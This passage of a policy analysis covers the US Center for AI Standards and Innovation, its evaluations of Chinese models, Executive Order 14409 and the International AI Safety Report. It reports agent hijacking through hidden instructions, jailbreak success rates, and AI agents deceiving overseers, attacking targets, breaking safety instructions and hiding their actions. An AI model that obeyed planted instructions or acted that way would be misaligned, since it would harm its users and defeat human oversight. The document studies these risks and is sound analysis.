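Lutnick told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He did not define "demonstrable", although the definition affects which risks qualify.

He probably meant risks for which testers can show in an experiment that a model has the relevant ability, for instance by checking whether it gives a novice correct instructions for a dangerous procedure. He can hardly have meant only harms that have already occurred, because biosecurity is one of his three examples and in June 2025 there was no known case of a biological attack carried out with AI's help.

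Several components of loss of control meet that standard. One is deceiving an overseer, as in Apollo Research's simulation of insider trading. Another is autonomous malicious behaviour, which Biden had told the institute to test for in his memorandum. No test can show in advance that people will lose control of an AI system altogether, just as no test shows a complete biological attack. In both cases, testers look for the abilities that would make the disaster possible.

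The risks from biological weapons and loss of control differ in one way. Some people clearly want biological weapons, so a model that can help them is dangerous whatever its own tendencies. For loss of control, testers must also find out whether a model would act against its overseers, and its behaviour in an invented scenario is weaker evidence of that. In June 2025, an official who wanted to exclude loss of control could reasonably argue that nobody had demonstrated this tendency outside a simulation. That argument became much harder to make in July 2026, when AI agents attacked real targets during tests by the British institute and OpenAI.

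Lutnick's wording allowed work on loss of control but did not require it, because "such as" leaves the list open and a focus on some subjects does not rule out work on others. The best evidence that the administration gave loss of control less weight is that its list omits "system autonomy" but otherwise closely follows Biden's.

The centre's tests leave out bias because its task is limited to risks that concern national security. The task also requires risks to be "demonstrable", but that condition does not exclude bias, which the British institute had demonstrated with its test of career advice.

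The word matters most for dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure, including slow changes such as growing dependence on AI and failures that current systems are too weak to produce. If the centre interpreted the word strictly, it would test mainly for risks that other researchers had already established, even though part of a measurement agency's job is to work out how to test for poorly understood dangers.

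### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July, seven weeks after the renaming, the administration published its AI Action Plan, which Trump had ordered in January. The plan covers AI policy across the government and recommends steps for many agencies. In the introduction, reproduced in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), an annotated version from the Washington security think tank CNAS, the administration promises to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". Unforeseen risks cannot yet be demonstrated, so the administration's aims were now broader than those in Lutnick's statement. However, the promise does not name an agency to do the monitoring.

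The centre appears in 17 of the plan's recommendations, one of them a repeat, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The centre's main job is to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with the companies that make them. The range of weapons is wider than in June and includes radiological, nuclear and explosive ones, for which other agencies would supply the expertise. The administration argued for testing American models on the grounds that they are the most advanced, so their dangers probably show what adversaries will soon have. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) put this section first among the parts that the Institute for Law & AI found promising, but warned that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it.

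The task on adversaries' systems repeats Lutnick's almost word for word and adds a particular focus on critical infrastructure. Under a separate recommendation, the centre is to study whether Chinese frontier models follow Communist Party talking points or censor their answers, and to publish the results "as appropriate". This was the centre's first explicit instruction to examine the political content of AI output, and it applied only to Chinese models. The administration planned to address what it calls ideological bias in American models through the government's purchasing rules.

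The plan also brings back part of what the June list left out. It recommends a technology programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, with help from the centre. Interpretability is the study of how a model arrives at its output, and robustness is a model's ability to withstand attempts to trick it. The administration said that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes its behaviour hard to predict and its use in defence risky. The centre would also help organise a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control and security flaws.

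People worried about losing control of AI would want research on control, but the plan does not use the term "loss of control" and presents the problem as an obstacle to using AI in military work. The research is one of 30 topics listed on the White House's official summary page, *America's AI Action Plan*, and it has three recommendations and no budget. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours safeguards on AI, was generous in placing it "at the heart" of the plan.

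Most of the centre's remaining tasks involve advising or assisting others:

- help agencies to evaluate the AI they use, and bring them together with researchers at least twice a year
- work with intelligence agencies on foreign frontier projects and on a standard for trustworthy AI
- help companies protect their AI from hackers and insiders
- contribute to security standards for data centres that handle secret material
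- support a new centre where operators of critical infrastructure can share information about threats to AI
- help to prepare incident response teams for failures and attacks involving AI

The administration also wanted the centre to recruit leading AI researchers and build up national security tests with outside institutions. This was a big recovery for an office whose staff had feared dismissals in February. It was also a lot of work for a small staff, and advising other agencies could easily take time away from testing.

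The plan gives some social questions to other agencies. Under a heading about empowering workers, it includes a research hub at the Department of Labor to study how AI affects jobs and wages, with regular analyses and scenarios for different rates of change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau would use their existing surveys for the same purpose. The government therefore commissioned assessments of one societal harm, but nothing similar on the environment. The plan treats the energy needs of data centres as a reason to build more power supply and speed up permits, and its introduction rejects "radical climate dogma".

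The administration wanted NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its general framework for managing AI risk. In 2024, the institute had referred developers to that framework, among other documents, for guidance on bias.

### The same mission or new priorities?

Observers disagreed about the new name from the first week. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who called the change "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson credited support from both parties and industry. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* agreed that the primary role looked "more or less the same", and included the change among several policies that had outlasted Biden despite the new rhetoric.

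A month later, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) took the opposite view in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*. They saw a shift away from reducing long-term risk and answering to the public, and towards innovation, speed and global competition. They also saw the influence of companies. In March, OpenAI had asked the government to remake the institute as a single "front door" for AI developers, which Carvão and colleagues summed up as "speed over scrutiny".

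Carvão's first reaction, the day after the announcement, had been milder. He thought the centre kept some of the institute's core objectives and might be a positive step, since he had long wanted government and industry to write standards together. He was less sure that security would be enough. In his view, security covers technical and operational matters, while safety can also include AI's effects on people and society, a subject he called "clearly out of fashion" in the new administration.

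Lutnick's statement supports Carson on the testing of American models, because the voluntary agreements, the three leading categories of danger and the joint work with security agencies all survived. The statement also weakens the argument about OpenAI, because Biden had already given the institute most of the "front door" role five months before OpenAI asked for it. OpenAI's other requests included relief from differing state laws, but Lutnick gave the centre no task concerning the states. Carvão and colleagues feared that the centre would streamline approvals, but American companies did not need its approval to release a model.

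Carvão and colleagues also analysed 10,068 public comments the White House received while preparing the Action Plan. About 94% of comments from civil society favoured public-interest aims, responsible AI and safety, while 41% of those from large technology companies supported faster development with fewer restraints. The administration's rhetoric was closer to the latter view. The comments are weak evidence about the centre itself, because they concerned national AI policy in general and the commenters were not a representative sample.

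The case for a change of priorities is stronger for the rest of the remit, where the instructions dropped autonomy and civil rights and added the job of opposing foreign regulation. A January 2026 briefing paper from the Republican-controlled House Science Committee (2026) stated that Lutnick had restructured "the institute and its responsibilities" as well as renaming it. Carson's phrase is accurate if the "core" means tests for weapons and cyberattacks, but it leaves out most of the other changes.

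Carson also had a reason to stress continuity. In February he had called the threatened cuts to NIST "a gift to China", and his group wanted a Republican administration to keep an office that Biden had founded. Praising the new centre as a bipartisan success was a sensible way to protect it. His description may still be true, but Carvão and colleagues had less to lose by pointing out what was missing.

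Neither reading depends much on the name. Officials had been ready to call the body the Center for AI Safety and Leadership while leaving its duties largely unchanged. If they had chosen that name and still adopted Lutnick's six tasks, the loss of "system autonomy" would have mattered just as much, but fewer people might have noticed it.

Carson and Carvão agreed that lawmakers should strengthen the centre. Carson asked them to give it enough resources and authority, and Carvão wanted Congress to fund it permanently and write its mission into law. The centre's funding was uncertain because the administration was proposing to cut NIST's budget, although MacKenzie noted that the administration planned to maintain funding for AI research. Like the British institute, the centre still had no statute setting its mission.

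## What the US centre assessed and what it stopped publishing

Between September 2025 and July 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation published five assessments of particular AI models, all of them Chinese. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told the centre to assess American systems as well as those of adversaries, but it published results for American models only as points of comparison.

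| Published | Chinese models tested | Abilities | Security and safeguards | Political censorship | Cost or popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Both |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Yes | No | Yes | Popularity |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | No | No | Cost |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Cyber only | Cyber only | No | No |

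Lutnick had named cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons as dangers. The centre measured hacking skill in all these assessments. It reported a separate biology test only for GLM-5.2. That test measures how readily and in how much detail a model answers sensitive questions, but not whether the answers are right. None of the main findings concerns chemical weapons, discrimination, or a model's willingness to evade its overseers.

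### The DeepSeek evaluation

The centre's first and broadest assessment compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and downloadable gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, staff used 19 benchmarks, or standardised tests, some of them public and others built by the centre with universities and federal agencies. Ticong (2025) explains in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that staff ran downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models instead of using the company's own service.

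The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every performance test. The gap was widest in hacking and software engineering. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 solved 73.5% of the tasks and V3.1 solved 40%, according to scores that CAISI reprinted in December. On a broad knowledge test, the best American score was 90.2% and V3.1's was 89%.

The cost result was more surprising, because DeepSeek was known for low prices. Across 13 benchmarks, one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini.

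The security tests covered two kinds of attack. In the first, agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent abandons its user's task and carries out the attacker's instead. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole login details. The second attack, jailbreaking, means wording a request so that a model answers when it should refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

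For the censorship test, staff asked politically sensitive questions and counted how often the answers repeated false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models repeated them four times as often as the American models. The centre also found that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and that the report showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

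### How well the design supports the conclusions

The security results are the most useful part of the evaluation. A company deciding whether to let an AI agent read its email needs to know how easily a stranger could take over the agent, and the model's maker has little reason to publicise this.

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, points out that the report contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft, and accuses NIST of turning open science into a "security scare". Hartford has an interest in the reputation of open models, but the point matters because Lutnick had specifically asked the centre to look for backdoors and covert malicious behaviour. A model that outsiders can easily trick is dangerous to its users, but that flaw is different from deliberate sabotage by its maker. Staff ran the models on the centre's own machines,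 so they couldn't learn what DeepSeek does with the data people type into its app.

The choice of American models also affected the result. The headline comparison is between one Chinese company and whichever of two American companies did better on each test. V3.1 had mixed results against gpt-oss, the only American model in the group that is also free to download. V3.1 solved 54.8% of a set of real software problems and gpt-oss solved 42.6%, but gpt-oss did better on both hacking tests. V3.1 also outscored Opus 4 on both mathematics tests. Lutnick's phrase "trailing far behind" fits the hacking results much better than it fits the other results.

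The political test would detect a model that repeats Beijing's account of a disputed event, but not one that repeats Washington's, because the AI Action Plan limited this task to Chinese models. The four-to-one ratio also doesn't show how common the problem is or in which languages it occurs. The centre's next evaluation gave more information on both.

### Four later evaluations

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model at the time, though behind the leading American ones. On the test questions, its answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, compared with 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. An American company that uses the model only in English would therefore see much less censorship than someone using it in Chinese. Few people were using it, since it had only a tenth as many downloads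 in its first month as DeepSeek R1 had in its first month.

For DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, the centre estimated how far China was behind. It used a simple version of item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

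A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The centre estimated these values from the test results, gave five subject areas equal weight, and put the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

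CAISI (2026) concluded that, by this measure, V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% on a software test the centre had built and kept private. A private test is better evidence because a model may have seen public questions during training. The centre also chose its tests before it saw the results, which counters the suspicion that it picked tests on which Chinese models do badly.

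V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. Seven months earlier, Lutnick's department had publicised the opposite result for DeepSeek's older models. The centre still published the new result, which is some evidence that its staff were not adjusting their findings to match the secretary's speeches.

CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called the Beijing company's model probably the most capable open model at its release in June. It found the model's hacking skills similar to those of an American model from four months earlier, which agrees with the British institute's estimate of a gap of four to seven months. GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known hijacking attack that staff tried, so the weakness they had found in DeepSeek's models was not common to all Chinese models. It refused requests less reliably, turning down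 most that were openly malicious but never refusing in ten tasks that involved building a working attack with no stated bad purpose.

The centre and the British institute tested Kimi K3 together, a week after Moonshot released it. In a simulated attack on a company network, the model got to step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models got to 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way in (CAISI, 2026).

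### American models as a yardstick

In its report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, the centre also published results showing more dangerous abilities in American models. One test gives a model a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scores how powerful an attack the model can build. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57.2%. Staff had switched off some of the American models' safeguards for this test, so the public versions would have been less helpful to an attacker.

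CAISI treats those figures as context and says little about what they mean for Americans. NIST's news listings include the evaluations of Chinese models but no comparable report on an American one. Older listings include a pre-release test of a model, run jointly with the British institute when both bodies still had "safety" in their names. By contrast, the British institute published a full account of Mythos Preview's hacking skills in April 2026, naming the model and giving its scores.

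The centre was still testing American models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in early May. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Such agreements give the centre access to models, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency. Later in May the Commerce Department removed the web page on the three new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

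Companies sometimes publish what government testers tell them. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI released with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released with Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute but none found by the American centre. The centre may have reported weaknesses that the companies did not publish.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, amid alarm about how people could misuse Mythos. Most of the order is about defending computer systems. For example, it required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with industry for finding and fixing software flaws. The third section, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full, changed who tests frontier models for the government.

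The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get it early. The government gets access for up to 30 days before those partners do, which may be well before the public release. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The order rules out compulsory licences or approval for new models.

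NIST, the centre's parent agency, is mentioned only among the officials whom the three agencies must consult. Biden's 2024 memorandum also left classified cyber tests to the NSA, but it gave the institute a wider list of dangers to test for. The new process covers only cyber capabilities, not biological weapons, loss of control or social harms.

Secrecy keeps test questions useful for longer, because developers haven't seen them, and lets the NSA draw on knowledge of attacks that it would never publish. But it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, objected that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. In the Federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), she proposed that government-funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory act as independent assessors, and that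 NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. This would keep the sensitive details secret while letting someone outside the NSA disagree with its assessments.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubted that CISA, one of the three agencies, was fit for the work, since the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order came with no new money and did not define a covered frontier model. The 60 days ended on 1 August. Six days later, Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the new process were still confidential.

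### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Amrith Ramkumar reported in the Wall Street Journal that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary, one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and the instruction came amid fears that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre would keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. Some officials complained that the president had given a new group work that the centre was already doing.

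The report's sources were anonymous, but two members of Congress asked about it. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's role but asked them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, and that open findings also help other researchers.

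Despite the pause, the centre published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. The first has 8 July on its cover but includes a share valuation from 17 July, so it must have come out later. Nobody in the administration has publicly explained why these two were acceptable. One likely reason is that they embarrass no American company and reveal little that a hostile government could not find out by testing the models itself. If that was the reasoning, the pause mostly hid information about American models, about which the centre had published little before.

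On 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick about a different omission. Khanna (2026) complained that the centre had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although its tasks under the Action Plan included studying both. He asked why officials had blocked the centre's reports and removed the web page on company agreements, and whether the centre would test future Chinese models for disinformation. He wanted answers by 1 September.

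Khanna was right that the censorship results had disappeared, but the June pause cannot be the original cause, because the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May, already lacked them. The centre may have dropped the test, or run it and kept the results private. The Action Plan called for publication only "as appropriate", which left that choice to the centre.

### Three directors in four months

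The centre had no settled leadership during this period. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as the centre's director, but he lasted four days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quotes a department official who thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided on a different direction. Transformer reported that the White House had intervened, partly out of dislike for Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the administration had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". The two accounts could both be true if the department was announcing a decision made by the White House.

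Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced Burns but resigned on 20 July, after three months. Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House had forced him out too, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described his departure only as a resignation. Arvind Raman became acting head while remaining director of NIST. He was still acting head on 8 November, when ABC News published *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story.

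The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News. Transformer put the centre's funds for 2026 at about $15 million, because it had also borrowed $10 million over two years from a federal technology fund. The British institute had almost six times as much money by that count, and more than three times the staff. A bill in the House, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise the centre's funding to $20 million and write its duties into law. A more ambitious draft would authorise $100 million.

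Funding explains some of the difference in output, since a small team that must test new American models for the government and new Chinese ones for the public will publish less than a team three times its size. But it can't explain why reports on finished tests stayed private.

Expertise seems to have been less of a problem. Transformer described the centre's technical staff as among the best in Washington and named Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research on language models at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. As his title indicates, some safety work continued after the centre dropped the word from its name. But the staff lacked influence. The centre had only a marginal role in the discussion when the administration put export controls on Mythos and Fable, and when it delayed and then approved GPT-5.6. It had apparently tested one of Anthropic's models days before the model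 went offline, but the decision came out of an argument among the president's advisers and some business leaders.

### Super intelligence and the White House

In September 2026 Trump signed another executive order, renaming artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI. The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for machines that outthink the best human minds in nearly every field, as Jason Blazakis explains in Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). The government now uses the term for all AI, including far less capable systems. Nothing in the centre's published work indicates that it has taken up the dangers of machines that people cannot control, though its new name could suggest this.

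A change in who the centre's staff report to may matter more than its second change of name. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that political appointees will change or soften findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan experts to make these judgements on the public's behalf. The Associated Press drew a comparison with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests vehicles and publishes the results, so buyers can check a car's rating regardless of the president's opinion of its manufacturer.

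Others think that working closely with the White House could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The episode with Anthropic's models gives some support to this argument, because good tests are of little use if decision-makers ignore them. Formal distance from the White House had not protected the centre, which was still reporting only to the Commerce Department when White House officials removed its director and paused its reports.

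The British institute's record suggests that a body can be close to government and still publish openly. One of its leaders also advises the prime minister, yet it has published unwelcome findings, including some about itself. In the US, the office that receives the centre's results belongs to the same White House that had told it to stop publishing them. The new reporting line may well give the centre more influence, but unless publication resumes, outsiders will find it hard to judge whether anyone has altered its findings. A law could require the centre to publish its results after a fixed delay. The House bill would help by making the centre more permanent, but its current duties leave publication largely up to the administration.

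### What still came out

ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That is fair for its assessments of particular models, the last of which dates from July, but the centre still helped produce work on how to test models.

On 28 October Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark developed with the centre. Their partnership began in February 2025, before the centre was first renamed. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject. DualChem has 600 expert-written questions, such as how to synthesise a particular substance, whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Earlier benchmarks had mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognise and refuse.

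Scale tried the questions on about 30 frontier models. The models answered roughly half correctly, and the best got about 67%. More worryingly, they usually answered even when they recognised that a question had a possible harmful use, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. This was the first published work from the centre's new era to concentrate on chemical risks, the last of Lutnick's three examples. Scale has a commercial interest in selling more such tests, and its policy chief told FedScoop that it could easily build them "over and over again".

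The researchers wanted to know about uplift, the help a person gets from a model beyond what they could manage without it. A model's score on exam questions is only indirect evidence of uplift, so the British institute had planned to compare novices with and without a model. On 24 November the American centre published a draft guide to measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and invited comments until 22 February. The abbreviation in the title was new, but the subject would have been normal for the old AI Safety Institute, whose 2024 draft guidance was also about measuring the risk of misuse.

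NIST started another testing programme in July, run by a different division. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported that the programme will grade models in selected areas on data that developers have not seen.

The president has also asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, for a report on the risks of AI. The White House mentioned the report in its statement to the Associated Press, along with a new Super Intelligence Force. As reported, the statement gave no deadline and did not say which risks the council would examine. The report could therefore cover much more than the cyber tests in Executive Order 14409, and recent events gave the council a reason to include loss of control. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump had asked the leading companies to sign a voluntary safety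 pact and do "tremendous self-policing". By November his administration had not said how it would check whether they were doing so.

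## The International AI Safety Report and the network of institutes

The Bletchley and Seoul summits led to an international scientific report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, and a network of national AI safety institutes. The report later lost almost half of its chapters on risk, although "safety" stayed in its title. The network removed the word from its name but kept the same ten members and much the same technical work.

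### Who decides what the report covers

The British government commissioned Bengio to chair the report, according to *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the government's page on how the project works. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Britain also commissioned the second edition, published in February 2026, according to IISD, a think tank on sustainable development. The British government owns the copyright in both editions.

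The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report. The chair has the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. Each country invited to the Bletchley summit can nominate someone to an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts and meets at least twice per report. If panel members can't agree, the chair decides, so no government has a veto. Anyone who still objects can ask for a footnote or an appendix.

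Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, wrote that it had been important to him that the British government agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists. The 2024 rules applied only to the interim and full versions of the first report, but the second report's team claimed the same freedom. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that its writers "jointly had full discretion" over the content.

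Governments do have less visible ways to influence the report. Many panel members are officials or advisers, and they see the drafts. The secretariat advises the chair on whom to recruit and how to make the text suitable for policymakers. Nine of the 14 secretariat staff named in the 2026 edition worked at the UK AI Security Institute, which Peter Kyle had told a year earlier not to focus on bias. The other five were at Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio works.

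### Two contents pages

The table compares the chapters on individual risks in the two editions, with the approximate number of pages in brackets.

| January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Harm to individuals through fake content (5) | AI-generated content and criminal activity (5) |
| Manipulation of public opinion (5) | Influence and manipulation (7) |
| Cyber offence (7) | Cyberattacks (7) |
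| Biological and chemical attacks (9) | Biological and chemical risks (7) |
| Reliability issues (4) | Reliability challenges (5) |
| Bias (8) | No chapter |
| Loss of control (10) | Loss of control (8) |
| Labour market risks (9) | Labour market impacts (5) |
| Global AI R&D divide (4) | No chapter |
| Market concentration and single points of failure (5) | No chapter |
| Risks to the environment (11) | No chapter |
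| Risks to privacy (5) | No chapter |
| Risks of copyright infringement (5) | No chapter |
| No chapter | Risks to human autonomy (7) |

The 2026 International AI Safety Report dropped the 2025 edition's chapters on bias, privacy, copyright, market concentration, environmental damage and the gap between countries in AI research and development. It kept those on cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and the labour market, and added a separate one on human autonomy, roughly people's ability to make up their own minds. It also moved the chapter on models that anyone can download from the part on risks to the part on managing them.

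The six chapters dropped from the second edition filled about 38 of the 87 pages on individual risks in the 2025 edition. The chapter on the environment was the longest of all, a page longer than the one on loss of control. The chapters on the remaining subjects also shrank, from 49 pages to 44 in total. Page counts depend on layout, but the second edition does not seem to have traded breadth for depth.

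The report can still briefly mention a subject that has no chapter. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister who wrote one of the forewords, lists "concentration of power" among the subjects of the 2026 edition, although no risk chapter has it in the title. But policymakers lost a dedicated summary of the evidence on each of the six subjects, updated by a large international team.

Bengio was more candid about the report's narrower scope than Kyle was about the British institute, whose work he promised "won't change". In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Bengio writes that "following extensive consultation, we have narrowed the scope to focus on 'emerging risks'", which he defines as "risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". He argues that a rigorous summary is especially valuable because these risks are so uncertain, and that a narrower report would complement other work, including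 that of the UN's new scientific panel on AI. In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues add that the 2025 edition "also addressed issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright".

### Why six chapters went

Bengio's scientific reason has some merit. Evidence about new capabilities is scarce and goes out of date within months, while researchers have studied bias and privacy for much longer. Governments also drew the distinction before the politics of 2025. The Bletchley declaration, which the second edition cites, singled out "particular safety risks" at the frontier and treated fairness and privacy as broader concerns. But the first edition came from the same summit and covered all of these subjects, so the Bletchley mandate alone cannot explain the change.

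The subjects also don't fit the criterion neatly. The report dropped its chapter on market concentration, which is arguably a frontier problem because few companies can afford to build the most capable models. It also dropped the chapter covering data centres' electricity use, which depends partly on how developers train and run those models. Yet it kept the chapter covering fake intimate images, which criminals can make with models well behind the frontier. Dropping copyright is easier to justify, since the dispute over training data would continue even if models stopped improving.

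The other official reason is the division of labour with the UN, but the UN panel did not yet exist when the report was being planned, from February to July 2025. The General Assembly established the panel on 26 August and, according to the UN, appointed its 40 members in February 2026, the same month that Bengio's second edition came out. Governments had been planning the panel since 2024, so his team could have expected it. Still, they were leaving subjects to a body that had no members yet and could not have promised to cover them.

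The panel took up at least part of the work in its preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists the report's seven domains, which include economic implications, "security, systems and environmental implications", and "human rights, information and democracy". The environment therefore returned to an international scientific report after about five months. Bias and privacy would fit under human rights, though neither is in the name of a domain, and copyright has no obvious place.

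The first thematic brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published on 21 September, is about loss of control, although the plan may have been for the panel to take the broad questions and leave the frontier to Bengio's report. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes what its members learnt from the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They were most concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that more capable agents could be stopped.

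The UN panel's brief covers the same subject as the International AI Safety Report. The overlap creates little conflict, since Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, and a brief on a recent incident serves a different purpose from an annual synthesis. But two international scientific bodies now study frontier AI, while it is unclear whether any studies copyright.

The remaining explanation is political pressure. No published evidence shows that a government asked Bengio to drop a chapter, but the circumstantial case is worth taking seriously. The two largest chapters dropped were on bias and the environment. Planning began in the same month that JD Vance attacked "ideological bias" in Paris and Kyle ruled out work on bias in Munich. Over the next few months, the Trump administration decided to remove climate change and diversity from NIST's framework for managing AI risk.

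The second edition also has much in common with the research agenda that the British institute published in May 2025, midway through the planning phase. The agenda covers crime, cyberattacks, dual-use science, autonomous systems and human influence, which all have close counterparts among the report's eight risk chapters. Its sixth subject, societal resilience, includes the labour market and overreliance on AI, and is also a chapter title in the report's part on risk management. Reliability is the only risk chapter without an obvious equivalent in the agenda. The agenda had no section on any of the six dropped subjects. The secretariat may have carried the institute's priorities into the report, or two groups that study the most capable models may have arrived at similar lists independently.

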